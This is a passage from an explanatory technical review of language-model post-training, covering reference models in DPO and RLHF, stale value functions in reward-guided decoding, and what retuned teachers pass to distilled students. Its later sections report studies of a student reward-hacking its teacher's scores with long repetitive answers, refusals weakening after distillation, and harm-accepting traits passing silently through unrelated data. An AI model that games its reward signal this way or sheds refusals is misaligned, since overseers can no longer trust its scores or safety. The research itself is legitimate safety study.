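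The paper's first experiment uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution is a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, one of which is the target. The broad reference is a model with six clusters, and the narrow reference is a student with four or three clusters, distilled from that model. The table gives average log-probabilities for the four-cluster student, and higher is better.

| Measure | Broad model | Distilled student |
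|---|---|---|
| Precision: the model's points under the true distribution | −2.27 | −2.27 |
| Recall: true points under the model | −2.01 | −2.96 |
| Target precision: the model's points under the target cluster | −34.8 | −51.5 |

Distillation left precision unchanged but reduced recall. Cha and Cho then compared aligning a model before distillation with aligning it afterward, using DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with 20 random seeds per setting. Aligning first gave higher rewards and better target precision in nearly every setting. Longer training did not make up for distilling first.

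The second experiment uses SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model stands in for the true distribution. A 360-million-parameter model trained on its text is the broad reference, and a 135-million-parameter student distilled from the broad reference is the narrow reference. The reward is higher for text to which another 135-million-parameter model, distilled at a low temperature, assigns high probability. All the text began with the word "The". Across three seeds, aligning first gave higher reward and target precision with both PPO and DPO. Recall was also higher with PPO, but slightly lower with DPO. These results appear only as plots, without exact figures.

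This experiment is weaker evidence about rare behaviours than the first. Distilling at a low temperature concentrates a model on common text, so the target was common behaviour. The broad reference was also nearly three times the size of the student, and a larger model might learn any target more easily. Tuning the same student twice, once with itself as the reference and once with the larger model, would separate the effect of the reference from the effect of model size. The preferences were synthetic, and neither experiment involved safety training. Together, the two experiments make a reasonable case for aligning first when the wanted behaviour is rare, but they do not show that alignment must come first.

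### Replacing, updating or removing the reference

If a reference is merely out of date, developers can switch to the model that training now starts from and recompute any stored margins. For DPO, this takes one pass over the preference data and no training. In reinforcement learning, the reference has to score every new practice answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of compute at scale.

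If the reference lacks the wanted behaviours, recomputing won't help. Aligning a broader model and distilling it again may help, but preference tuning then has to run on the larger model, and every later retuning requires another distillation.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) proposes updating the reference during training. Its method, TR-DPO, either replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals or blends the policy's weights into the reference after each step. A full replacement makes the two margins equal again, so the loss returns to 0.693 and the weight to 0.5 on every pair, including those that had stalled.

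On Llama-3-8B after SFT, fully replacing the reference model during training raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 18.2% to 27.7%, although the DPO score came from another group's paper. Results on other models were less consistent. On Pythia 6.9B, the blended version lost more comparisons against ordinary DPO than it won, on both dialogue and summarisation. The best interval between replacements may also vary widely, since the experiments used 512 steps for Pythia and 32 for Llama 3. Updating the reference model also means that stored margins can't be used.

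SimPO removes the reference, which also saves the memory and computation needed to run it. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called HyPO, which treats negative reference margins as zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The table shows length-corrected win rates from their comparison of the methods on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
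|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| TR-DPO | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

HyPO's average lead over DPO on the Llama models fell from 8.9 points to 4.7 without two additions, a better reference and an additional margin. Yang and colleagues tested the same clipping of negative margins, and it scored 23.9% against 34.0% for CPO, so the best way to handle badly ranked pairs is not settled. All these scores measure how highly a language model rates the answers. They don't measure how far each method moved the trained model from its starting point, or whether that model still refuses the requests it should.

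When engineers deliberately use a better reference, the loss also no longer starts at 0.693. They then need another way to confirm that they loaded the intended model, such as comparing a few of its margins with known values.

The theoretical case for updating the reference is stronger in reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, first moves probability from bad answers to mediocre ones. The average reward rises while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model end up near the best possible reward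 is also too weak to stop the fall.

Resetting the reference to the latest model allows a strong penalty at every stage. If training solves each stage exactly, ten stages at β = 1 lead to the same distribution as one run at β = 0.1, but the probability of the best answer never falls along the way. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms with resets avoid the collapse in a simplified class of models. Their result doesn't cover DPO. A constructed example shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

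### The case for a fixed reference

A fixed reference limits how far tuning can move a model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a short proof. The ideal policy must score at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference itself, which has no penalty. Its gain in average reward must therefore cover its own penalty, so

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ reward gain / β.

With β = 0.1 and a reward gain of 0.5, the ideal RLHF policy is at most 5 nats from the reference. The paper uses this bound to argue that preference tuning changes how a model uses its stored knowledge without erasing much of it. However, DPO can exceed the bound because its loss has no minimum at which training would stop.

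Updating the reference loosens the limit on drift. In the three-token example, tuning towards B at β = 0.5 raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.76 and moves the model 0.45 nats from the original. If developers then reset the reference and tune again, B's probability rises to 0.96. The model is then 0.15 nats from its current reference but 1.00 nats from the original. On a chart that shows only the distance from the current reference, drift would appear to have slowed, even though the distance from the original had more than doubled.

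Extra drift is not always harmful. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that models trained with an updated reference moved further from the SFT model, yet a GPT-4 judge rated their answers higher than those of ordinary DPO models at the same distance. But the further a model moves, the more its behaviour depends on the reward or preference data being right. If the original reference was safety-trained and the new data contains few harmful requests, the penalty for moving away from that reference may be the main part of the training objective that preserves the model's refusals. A team in that position has good reason to keep the reference fixed. If it does update the reference, it can keep a copy of the original and measure the model's distance from both, on harmful requests as well as ordinary ones.

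## Do reward and value models still steer a model that has been retuned?

Unlike a reference model, a reward or value model can also steer a finished chat model while it writes. This method, reward-guided decoding, aims at the same tilted distribution as RLHF but leaves the model's weights alone. Each token takes four steps:

1. The chat model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a few candidates, often ten.
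2. A scorer estimates how good an answer each candidate would lead to.
3. The software multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(score/β). A smaller β gives the score more influence, so 1/β is the guidance strength.
4. The software takes the candidate with the highest product, or samples in proportion to the products, and adds the token to the text.

Retuning the chat model changes the probabilities in step 1. Whether the scores in step 2 are still right depends on the kind of scorer.

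### Reward models and value functions

A reward model gives a finished answer a score, r, whichever model wrote it. A value function predicts that score from an unfinished answer:

value(prefix) = Σ P(rest | prefix) × r(prefix + rest).

Here P is the probability that a particular chat model assigns to each possible continuation of the prefix. Retuning that model changes P, so the correct value changes even if the reward model stays the same. Unlike a reward model, a value function is therefore defined for a specific chat model.

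*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of each kind. In ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), a reward model scores the text so far plus each candidate token, as if the answer ended there. Controlled decoding trains a value function in advance. The chat model writes several answers to each training prompt, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from each partial answer. For every token except the last, the training target depends on the chat model, because the target is the average of the value function's own predictions one token later, weighted by the chat model's probabilities.

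Their version of the value function reads the chat model's internal state, as an EAGLE draft model does, so retuning can also disrupt its input. A separate value model that reads only the text avoids that problem.

A reward model can still misjudge a retuned model's answers if they are unlike the ones it learned from. Reward models often disagree even on ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten answers to each prompt and ranked them with different reward models. Two reward models disagreed on 40% of the pairs of answers and chose the same best answer for only 20% of the prompts. Some of this disagreement arose because they had learned from different people's preferences. But at least one of them would poorly predict what a given user wants, and its predictions could be even less accurate for a retuned model with a new style.

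### A worked example

Suppose a company fits a value function to its chat model. For one legitimate request, answers that start with opening A succeed 90% of the time, and answers that start with opening B succeed 50% of the time. The company then safety-trains the model, which now refuses after A in 80% of cases. If the other 20% succeed as often as before, A's success rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, while B's stays at 0.50. The stored value function still returns 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B, so it ranks A above B.

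The damage depends on the guidance strength. Suppose that without steering, the new model would choose A 20% of the time and B 80%. The table shows how often its answers would succeed.

| Guidance strength, 1/β | With the old value function | With a refitted value function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If safety training had lowered the value of both openings by the same amount, the old value function would have steered just as well as a new one, because only the differences between candidates affect the choice.

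The value of a partial answer also depends only on what the model writes after it. If safety training changed only the first token of a reply, every partial answer that already had a first token would keep its old value. The Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues studied came fairly close to this. Even an accurate value function could then cause trouble if it predicts helpfulness, because it would favour a compliant opening when the request is harmful, and the model would probably keep complying. Safety training that teaches a model to stop or refuse partway through makes more of the stored values wrong, as in the example.

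### Steering with a small model's logits

Developers can also steer a large model with two versions of a small one, a method known as proxy tuning. They tune the small model and keep a copy from before the tuning. At each step, the software takes the large model's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), adds those of the tuned small model and subtracts those of the untuned copy. This multiplies the large model's probability for each token y by

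small tuned(y) / small untuned(y).

The large model then behaves roughly as if it had been tuned itself. In the three-token example, if the small model has learned the preference for B, proxy tuning raises the large model's probability for B from 0.30 to 0.76.

Suppose the developers give the large model the same tuning directly but forget to switch off the small models. The tilt then applies twice and raises the probability of B to 0.96, as does a second round of tuning from a reset reference. If B is the start of a refusal to a borderline request, the model goes from refusing about three times in four to refusing almost always. This happens even though neither small model has changed, because the difference between them was meant for a large model without the tuning.

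Applying a preference twice isn't always harmful, since the original tuning may have been too weak. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately did something close to this. They tuned several copies of Llama-2-7B with PPO and averaged the copies' weights to make a model that balances two goals. They then steered this model with the log-ratio between the averaged tuned copies and the model from before PPO. This ratio, which they call an implicit value model, is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. For comparison, they trained explicit value models, which predict the reward directly. The table gives hypervolume, a measure of how good a range of trade-offs between two rewards each method can reach. Higher is better, and both kinds of value model are the averaged versions.

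| Goals | No steering | Implicit value model | Explicit value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 9.46 | 9.65 | 10.09 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.87 | 7.17 | 7.04 |
| Faithful and well-liked summaries | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.50 |

Steering with the implicit value model improved every score by 2% to 6%, so applying similar tuning twice did no visible harm. But Xie and colleagues used validation data to choose the guidance strength for each task. Engineers who didn't realise that the large model had already been tuned this way would have no reason to adjust the strength. The scores also come from reward models, which may still give high scores to a model that overdoes what they reward.

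The gain was smallest on humour, which Xie and colleagues attribute to an unstable PPO run. The model repeatedly moved so far from its starting point that they had to stop the run early. An implicit value model inherits any flaws in the tuned model it comes from. This problem differs from staleness because the tuning was poor from the start.

The explicit value models partly counter the worry about staleness. They learned from preference data, and their definition assumes that the reference model will finish the answer. Yet they improved two of the three scores for PPO-tuned models and slightly lowered the third. A value function can therefore help a model it was not fitted to, at least when both serve the same goals.

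### Value functions in use

The value function with the best claim to fit its model is one that was trained alongside it. PPO trains a value network together with the chat model, and developers usually throw the network away afterwards. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Before choosing each token, their software, PPO-MCTS, runs a number of simulations:

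1. It follows promising branches from the current text until it reaches a partial answer it has not yet examined.
2. It adds the chat model's most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. It gets a score for the partial answer from the value network.
4. It updates the average scores along the path.

The software then favours the token whose branch it visited most often. Some versions of tree search finish each answer to see how it turns out, but Liu and colleagues skip this to save time, so the search relies heavily on the value network.

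Compared with sampling from the same chat model, PPO-MCTS raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment by 34 percentage points for positive targets and 26 for negative ones. It also cut toxicity by 34%, and human judges preferred its chatbot replies somewhat more often. Using the value network to pick the best of 50 finished texts barely raised the share with the requested sentiment, so most of the benefit came from steering during generation.

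In all these tests, the network and the chat model came from the same training run. Liu and colleagues give this match as one reason the method works, but they did not test the old network with a retuned chat model. The network predicts the final reward minus the penalties for moving away from the reference model, so its predictions would be out of date if the chat model, the reward model or the reference model changed.

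A newly trained value function can also fail. Wang and colleagues steered two chat models on HH-RLHF, which has conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on SHP, which has Reddit-style questions. The table shows average reward. Scores are comparable only within a row because each chat model had its own reward model.

| Chat model and prompts | No steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
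|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | no improvement |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | no improvement |

They looked into the Llama failure on HH-RLHF. With one reward model, controlled decoding made the answers worse even at low guidance strength. With another, the best gain was 0.06, which they could not distinguish from noise. Doubling the training data didn't help, and neither did trying other learning rates or value function designs.

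The value function learned from the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same aligned model it was steering, so alignment had not made it stale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may respond quite differently to the training and test prompts, so what the value function learned did not carry over. ARGS would avoid this problem because it has no learned value function.

Their explanation is plausible but untested. On Qwen, a value function trained on SHP with their own modified rewards still worked on HH-RLHF and on a set of harmful questions, so value functions don't always fail on new prompts. To check the explanation for Llama, researchers could take partial answers to the training prompts and the new prompts, have the model finish each one many times, and compare the average reward with the value function's prediction. The explanation would gain support if the predictions were accurate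 only on the training prompts.

### Process reward models and the models they score

The most direct measurements of mismatch come from mathematics. Despite its name, a process reward model is usually a value function, because its training data come from having a model finish each partial solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error on a new model into two parts:

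score − new success rate = (score − old success rate) + (old success rate − new success rate).

The first bracket is the scorer's error on the model it learned from, and the second is the mismatch between models. For opening A in the worked example, the total error is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. All of it comes from the mismatch, because the score was exactly right for the old model.

Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on visual mathematics problems. Its errors centred on zero on held-out problems of a familiar kind, with success rates measured in the same way as for the training data. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finished the solutions instead, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. The two tests used different problem sets, which may explain part of the difference. The models also differed in ability, and the experiment did not involve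 alignment.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested one process reward model on six language models and also found that it was usually too optimistic. They say the problem is worse for weaker models, but their figures don't fully support this. Four of the six models form two pairs, and the models in each pair come from the same original model. One received ordinary chat tuning, and the other learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table compares them on MATH500, a standard benchmark, and on the harder AIME competition. Calibration error refers to the reward model's predictions of success. The last three columns give accuracy on MATH500 with a single answer, the best of 64 answers, and beam search, which uses the reward model's scores to decide which partial solutions to continue.

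| Model | Calibration error, MATH500 | Calibration error, AIME | One answer | Best of 64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat-tuned | 0.237 | 0.284 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-distilled | 0.131 | 0.476 | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat-tuned | 0.098 | 0.355 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, R1-distilled | 0.110 | 0.508 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

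On AIME, the R1-distilled models had the largest errors of the six, although they were better at solving the competition's problems than their chat-tuned counterparts. On MATH500, the R1-distilled Llama had a smaller error than the chat-tuned one. How a model was tuned therefore seems to affect the error, but not always in the same direction.

Choosing among finished answers worked well for all four models. Beam search did slightly better for the chat-tuned models but clearly worse for the R1-distilled ones. This could be because the process reward model misjudged unfinished reasoning in an unfamiliar style, but beam search may also handle very long solutions badly for other reasons.

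Scores that are too high can still steer a model well. Best-of-64 selection and beam search use only the order of the scores, and accuracy rose for all four models despite the poor calibration. The exact values matter when software uses them to decide how much work to do. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a model that succeeds with probability p needs about ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) tries. For opening A, the old value of 0.90 gives 2 tries, but the true value of 0.18 gives 24. With only 2 tries, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 33%.

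Park and colleagues saw this happen with the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. With the original scores, their software stopped after about 1 answer instead of 64, and accuracy was 46.7%, no better than with a single answer. After they refitted the scorer, accuracy rose to 62.2% with 36% of the full budget.

Some process reward models seem to remain useful as the model they score changes. *rePIRL* (2026) used a fixed process reward model to train a new copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. The trained model did about as well as one trained with rewards for correct final answers. The reward model came from the same base model, which may have helped. It also learned through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, so its scores may depend less on one model's success rate.

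None of these experiments isolates preference tuning or safety training as the cause of a failure. To do that, researchers could fit a value function to a chat model, safety-train the model, and have the original and safety-trained versions finish the same partial answers. The difference in their average reward would measure the mismatch. A copy fine-tuned on neutral data would again serve as the control.

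### Refit, steer less or score finished answers

Refitting is the most complete repair. The retuned model finishes a set of partial answers, the reward model scores the results, and the value function learns from the new scores. Xie and colleagues needed about 22 hours of GPU time for each of their explicit value models. Park and colleagues replaced and trained only the last layer of their process reward model, using 500 mathematics questions. For the R1-distilled Qwen model, this cut the calibration error on AIME from 0.508 to 0.069. Some of that improvement may come from the reward model learning that AIME problems are hard, rather than learning about the Qwen model.

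While a model is still in training, developers have to refit its reward model repeatedly. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop that fits a new process reward model to the latest version of the agent in each round. The loop also keeps the next version of the agent close to the latest one, because the reward model's scores can become less accurate as the agent changes. The paper gives this drop in accuracy as a reason for the design but does not measure it.

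A simple rescaling of the old scores takes less work than refitting but is often not enough. In the worked example, any adjustment that lowers high scores without changing their order still leaves A ranked above B. Qiao and colleagues use several scorers and give more weight to the lowest scores. This counteracts overestimation, but if every scorer learned from the old model, they would probably all still score A higher.

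Reducing the guidance strength limits the harm from a stale value function. In the example, cutting the strength from 10 to 2 raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.39, but the model achieves 0.44 without steering, because any steering towards the wrong opening lowers the success rate. Lower strength is a better remedy when the scores are right but the software gives them too much weight. When Wang and colleagues increased the strength of ARGS on Qwen3-8B, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers as at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. This problem did not occur at the lowest strength, and capping the reward for each token also prevented it. For proxy tuning, the obvious fix is to switch off the small models once the large model has the same tuning.

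Steering has less effect on tokens that retuning has made very unlikely, which limits both its harm and its benefit. ARGS chooses only from the model's most likely tokens, and raising their number from 10 to 20 did not increase its reward on Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward is often too weak to overcome a large gap in the model's probabilities. Xie and colleagues likewise found that changing the guidance strength could not make one fixed model suit very different preferences.

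The remaining option is a scorer that doesn't depend on the chat model, as in ARGS. Retuning the chat model can't make this scorer outdated the way it can a value function, but the scorer also doesn't account for what the model will write next. If the reward model scores opening A highly, ARGS will choose it, and the refusal will follow.

Scoring finished answers avoids this, because any refusal is already in the text. In the example, the retuned model succeeds 44% of the time without steering. If it writes four separate answers and the reward model ranks a successful answer first whenever there is one, the user gets a successful answer about 90% of the time. This takes four times as much generation and still depends on the reward model scoring the new model's style correctly. It is probably the safest temporary choice for a company that has just retuned its chat model but not yet refitted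 the value function.

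## Why can a retuned teacher train a worse student?

A student model needs more from its teacher than correct answers, so retuning can make a teacher less useful without lowering its test scores. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same student, Qwen3-4B, separately with two mathematics teachers. Both teachers were Qwen3-8B models trained with reinforcement learning, but one was also penalised for long answers. Its answers averaged 4,356 tokens, compared with 5,036 for the other. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, on which the student scored 46.33% before this training.

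| Training | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| With the ordinary teacher | 58.98% | 58.96% |
| With the brief teacher | 58.92% | 56.88% |
| Reinforcement learning with no teacher | n/a | 57.40% |

With the brief teacher, the student did slightly worse than with no teacher. Testing only the teachers would have missed this, and on some benchmarks it would have been misleading. On the 2026 AIME problems, the brief teacher scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary one, but its student scored 5.2 points lower than the ordinary teacher's student. The student did worse on nine of the ten benchmarks, so the drop is probably not noise, although the comparison seems to use one training run per teacher.

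An accuracy test shows whether the teacher's method works for the teacher, but a smaller student may not be able to carry it out. Suppose a teacher can solve a problem by a long route or a short one and succeeds 90% of the time with either. The student succeeds 80% of the time with the long route but only 30% with the short one. A length penalty then reduces the teacher's use of the long route from 90% of the time to 10%. The teacher still scores 90%, but a student that copies its mix of routes falls from 75% to 35%.

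This student could reach 80% by always taking the long route, so imitating the teacher as closely as possible does not produce the best student. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a simplified class of models. It constructs a case in which directly matching a biased teacher leaves a lasting error, even with perfect optimisation and a teacher that outperforms every possible student.

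Preference tuning and safety training differ from a length penalty, but they can also change how a model reaches and words its answers.

### What each kind of distillation needs from the teacher

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student is trained on them by SFT. The student is trained only on the tokens the teacher chose, so the examples need to be correct and varied. If tuning narrows the teacher's range of answers, the student has fewer kinds of answer to learn from.

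In the second kind, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training usually minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), which weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. The student also learns about tokens the teacher did not choose, provided the teacher's probabilities are informative. In the three-token example, rewarding A raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.88. B is still 1.5 times as likely as C, but together they now carry 12% of the weight instead of 50%, so the student gets a much weaker signal about how the alternatives compare.

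In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), on the student's own text. A common version gives each token the score

ln[teacher(token) / student(token)].

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.02, the score is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, but the teacher has to score text that it might never have generated.

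Wang, Li and colleagues used a variant of this method. A program checks whether the student's answer is correct, and the teacher's probabilities then determine which tokens of a correct answer get the most credit. They attribute the drop to the brief teacher giving extra credit to tokens that cut the reasoning short, even when this skips steps that a smaller model still needs.

### Students can exploit the teacher's scores

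Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a more severe failure in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They used Qwen3-4B to score answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much weaker model with no chat tuning, and tested the trained student on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers that hit the limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
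| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so an engineer watching it would have seen no sign of a problem. The student had learned to earn high scores from the teacher without writing good answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The flaw was visible before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's score, the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. Repetitive answers probably score well because repetition is easy to predict. The teacher would rarely start repeating itself, but once the text is repeating, it gives each further repetition a high probability.

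The teacher's tuning alone does not explain this collapse, because the same teacher worked better when the researchers changed other parts of the training. Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four competition benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already been through SFT raised it to 16.4% and avoided the repetition entirely, though that student was also better to begin with. The problem is therefore how well the teacher's scoring fits the student's writing. Retuning either model could spoil a fit that used to work, but this experiment did not test that.

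Even a well-matched teacher gives uneven guidance. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple, 2026) estimates how much each possible next token would raise the student's chance of a correct answer, then checks whether the teacher pushes in the same direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, weighted agreement for a small Qwen student on reading questions was 0.110 in failed attempts and 0.046 in successful ones. None of the eight teacher set-ups tested was best everywhere.

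This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang, Li and colleagues that using the teacher on wrong answers as well as right ones lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 8.8 points. But their method multiplies the penalty for a wrong answer by the teacher's preference for each token, so the tokens the teacher rates most highly receive the largest penalty. Even good guidance from the teacher could do harm when the software applies it this way.

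### Teachers whose scores favour wrong answers

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured how often a teacher's scores would mislead a student. They had students write several solutions to each problem, then compared the teacher's scores for solutions with right and wrong answers. The teacher scored the wrong solution higher on 22% to 66% of problems, depending on the task and the models. A larger teacher did not reliably help. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many fields, this happened on 60% of problems with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and 66% with Qwen3-32B.

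These scores add up over a whole solution, so they also depend on its length. The teachers were ordinary released models with no untuned versions for comparison, so we can't tell from the percentages whether tuning caused the problem.

Their second experiment does isolate the teacher's tuning. They fine-tuned each teacher with a three-part reward. The first part rewarded good answers, the second kept the teacher close to its original version, and the third pulled it towards a small model that stood in for the student. Reversing the sign of the third part pushed the teacher away from the small model. The table shows accuracy on moderately hard mathematics problems.

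| Version of the teacher | Gemma 12B teacher | Gemma 4B student | Qwen 8B teacher | Qwen 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| Tuned towards a small model | 65.6% | 52.3% | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| Tuned away from a small model | 64.9% | 16.5% | 65.1% | 21.5% |

Before distillation, the students scored 41.3% and 52.6%. Both retuned versions of each teacher scored higher than the original, but one improved the student and the other severely damaged it. Zhan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the harmful version to stop competitors from copying a model. Ordinary preference tuning would probably not push a teacher away from its students so strongly, because its reward doesn't encourage that. The experiment still shows that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches.

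The share of wrong solutions that the teacher favours is also not enough to predict how well its student will perform. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, tuning Qwen away from the small model barely changed this share, from 47.6% to 47.2%. But the tuned teacher's student scored 12.3%, compared with 45.7% for the original teacher's student.

### Do refusals survive distillation?

A student does not automatically inherit its teacher's refusals. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tested this with a Llama 3 base model trained on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the teacher failed to refuse 14% of the time, the base model before this training 78%, and the student 94%. The student also had the highest share of answers that broke safety rules, but the teacher's share (66%) was higher than the base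 model's (46%), so the teacher may not have been a good example of safe behavior.

Distillation can also weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled safety-trained teachers into smaller safety-trained students, using only harmless instructions. They varied whether the text shown to each model during training had the usual chat template around it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after distillation, with every student tested using its normal chat template.

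| Chat template during training | Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Neither model | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Teacher only | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Student only | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Both models | 39.8% | 51.4% |

In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, using the template only for the student did little damage. The large losses appeared when both models used it, which is also the most natural way to set up the training. These results don't fit well with their conclusion that the student's template is the main cause.

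Much of this damage would have happened without a teacher. After Gemma was fine-tuned on the same instructions with the chat template but no distillation, 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests succeeded, slightly more than after distillation. For Llama, 22.5% of HarmBench requests succeeded after fine-tuning without distillation, compared with 39.8% after distillation. Further training on harmless text therefore explains the result for Gemma, while the teacher's probabilities seem to have added to the harm for Llama.

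Developers can deliberately transfer safety behaviour from a teacher to a student. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation from a teacher steered so strongly that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student became safer without copying this over-refusal. A company that has safety-trained its teacher should include harmful requests in the distillation data and test the student's refusals separately, because harmless data gives the student no refusals to imitate.

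### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can learn a behaviour from its teacher even when the training data leaves that behaviour out. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

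Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

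A student can also inherit a teacher's weakened refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusal in a teacher by altering its internal state, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. When the altered Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. Less of the effect transferred in Llama 2, where a teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 5%, and a teacher at 94% produced a student at 25%.

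Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, come closer to testing what a retuned teacher passes on. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios in which business goals conflict with human safety, one to accept the risk of harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained students on only the correct answers. In new scenarios with the same conflict, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the risk-accepting one. A Granite student, from a different model family, avoided harm 52% and 28% of the time, respectively.

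The questions, students and training method were the same, so the difference must have come from the teacher's tuning. Part of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. DPO on safety data made the students more cautious but did not close the gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original one. The effect was weaker and less consistent with a different teacher, Mistral-Small.

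A standard safety test would not have revealed the problem in either the teacher or the student. The harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests, not significantly more than the original's 4.5%. The students' refusals showed no consistent relationship to their teachers' tuning. Like König and colleagues, Tang and Yen trained their students with add-ons, so it is unclear whether these effects would persist if all the weights were trained.

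### When a tuned teacher trains a better student

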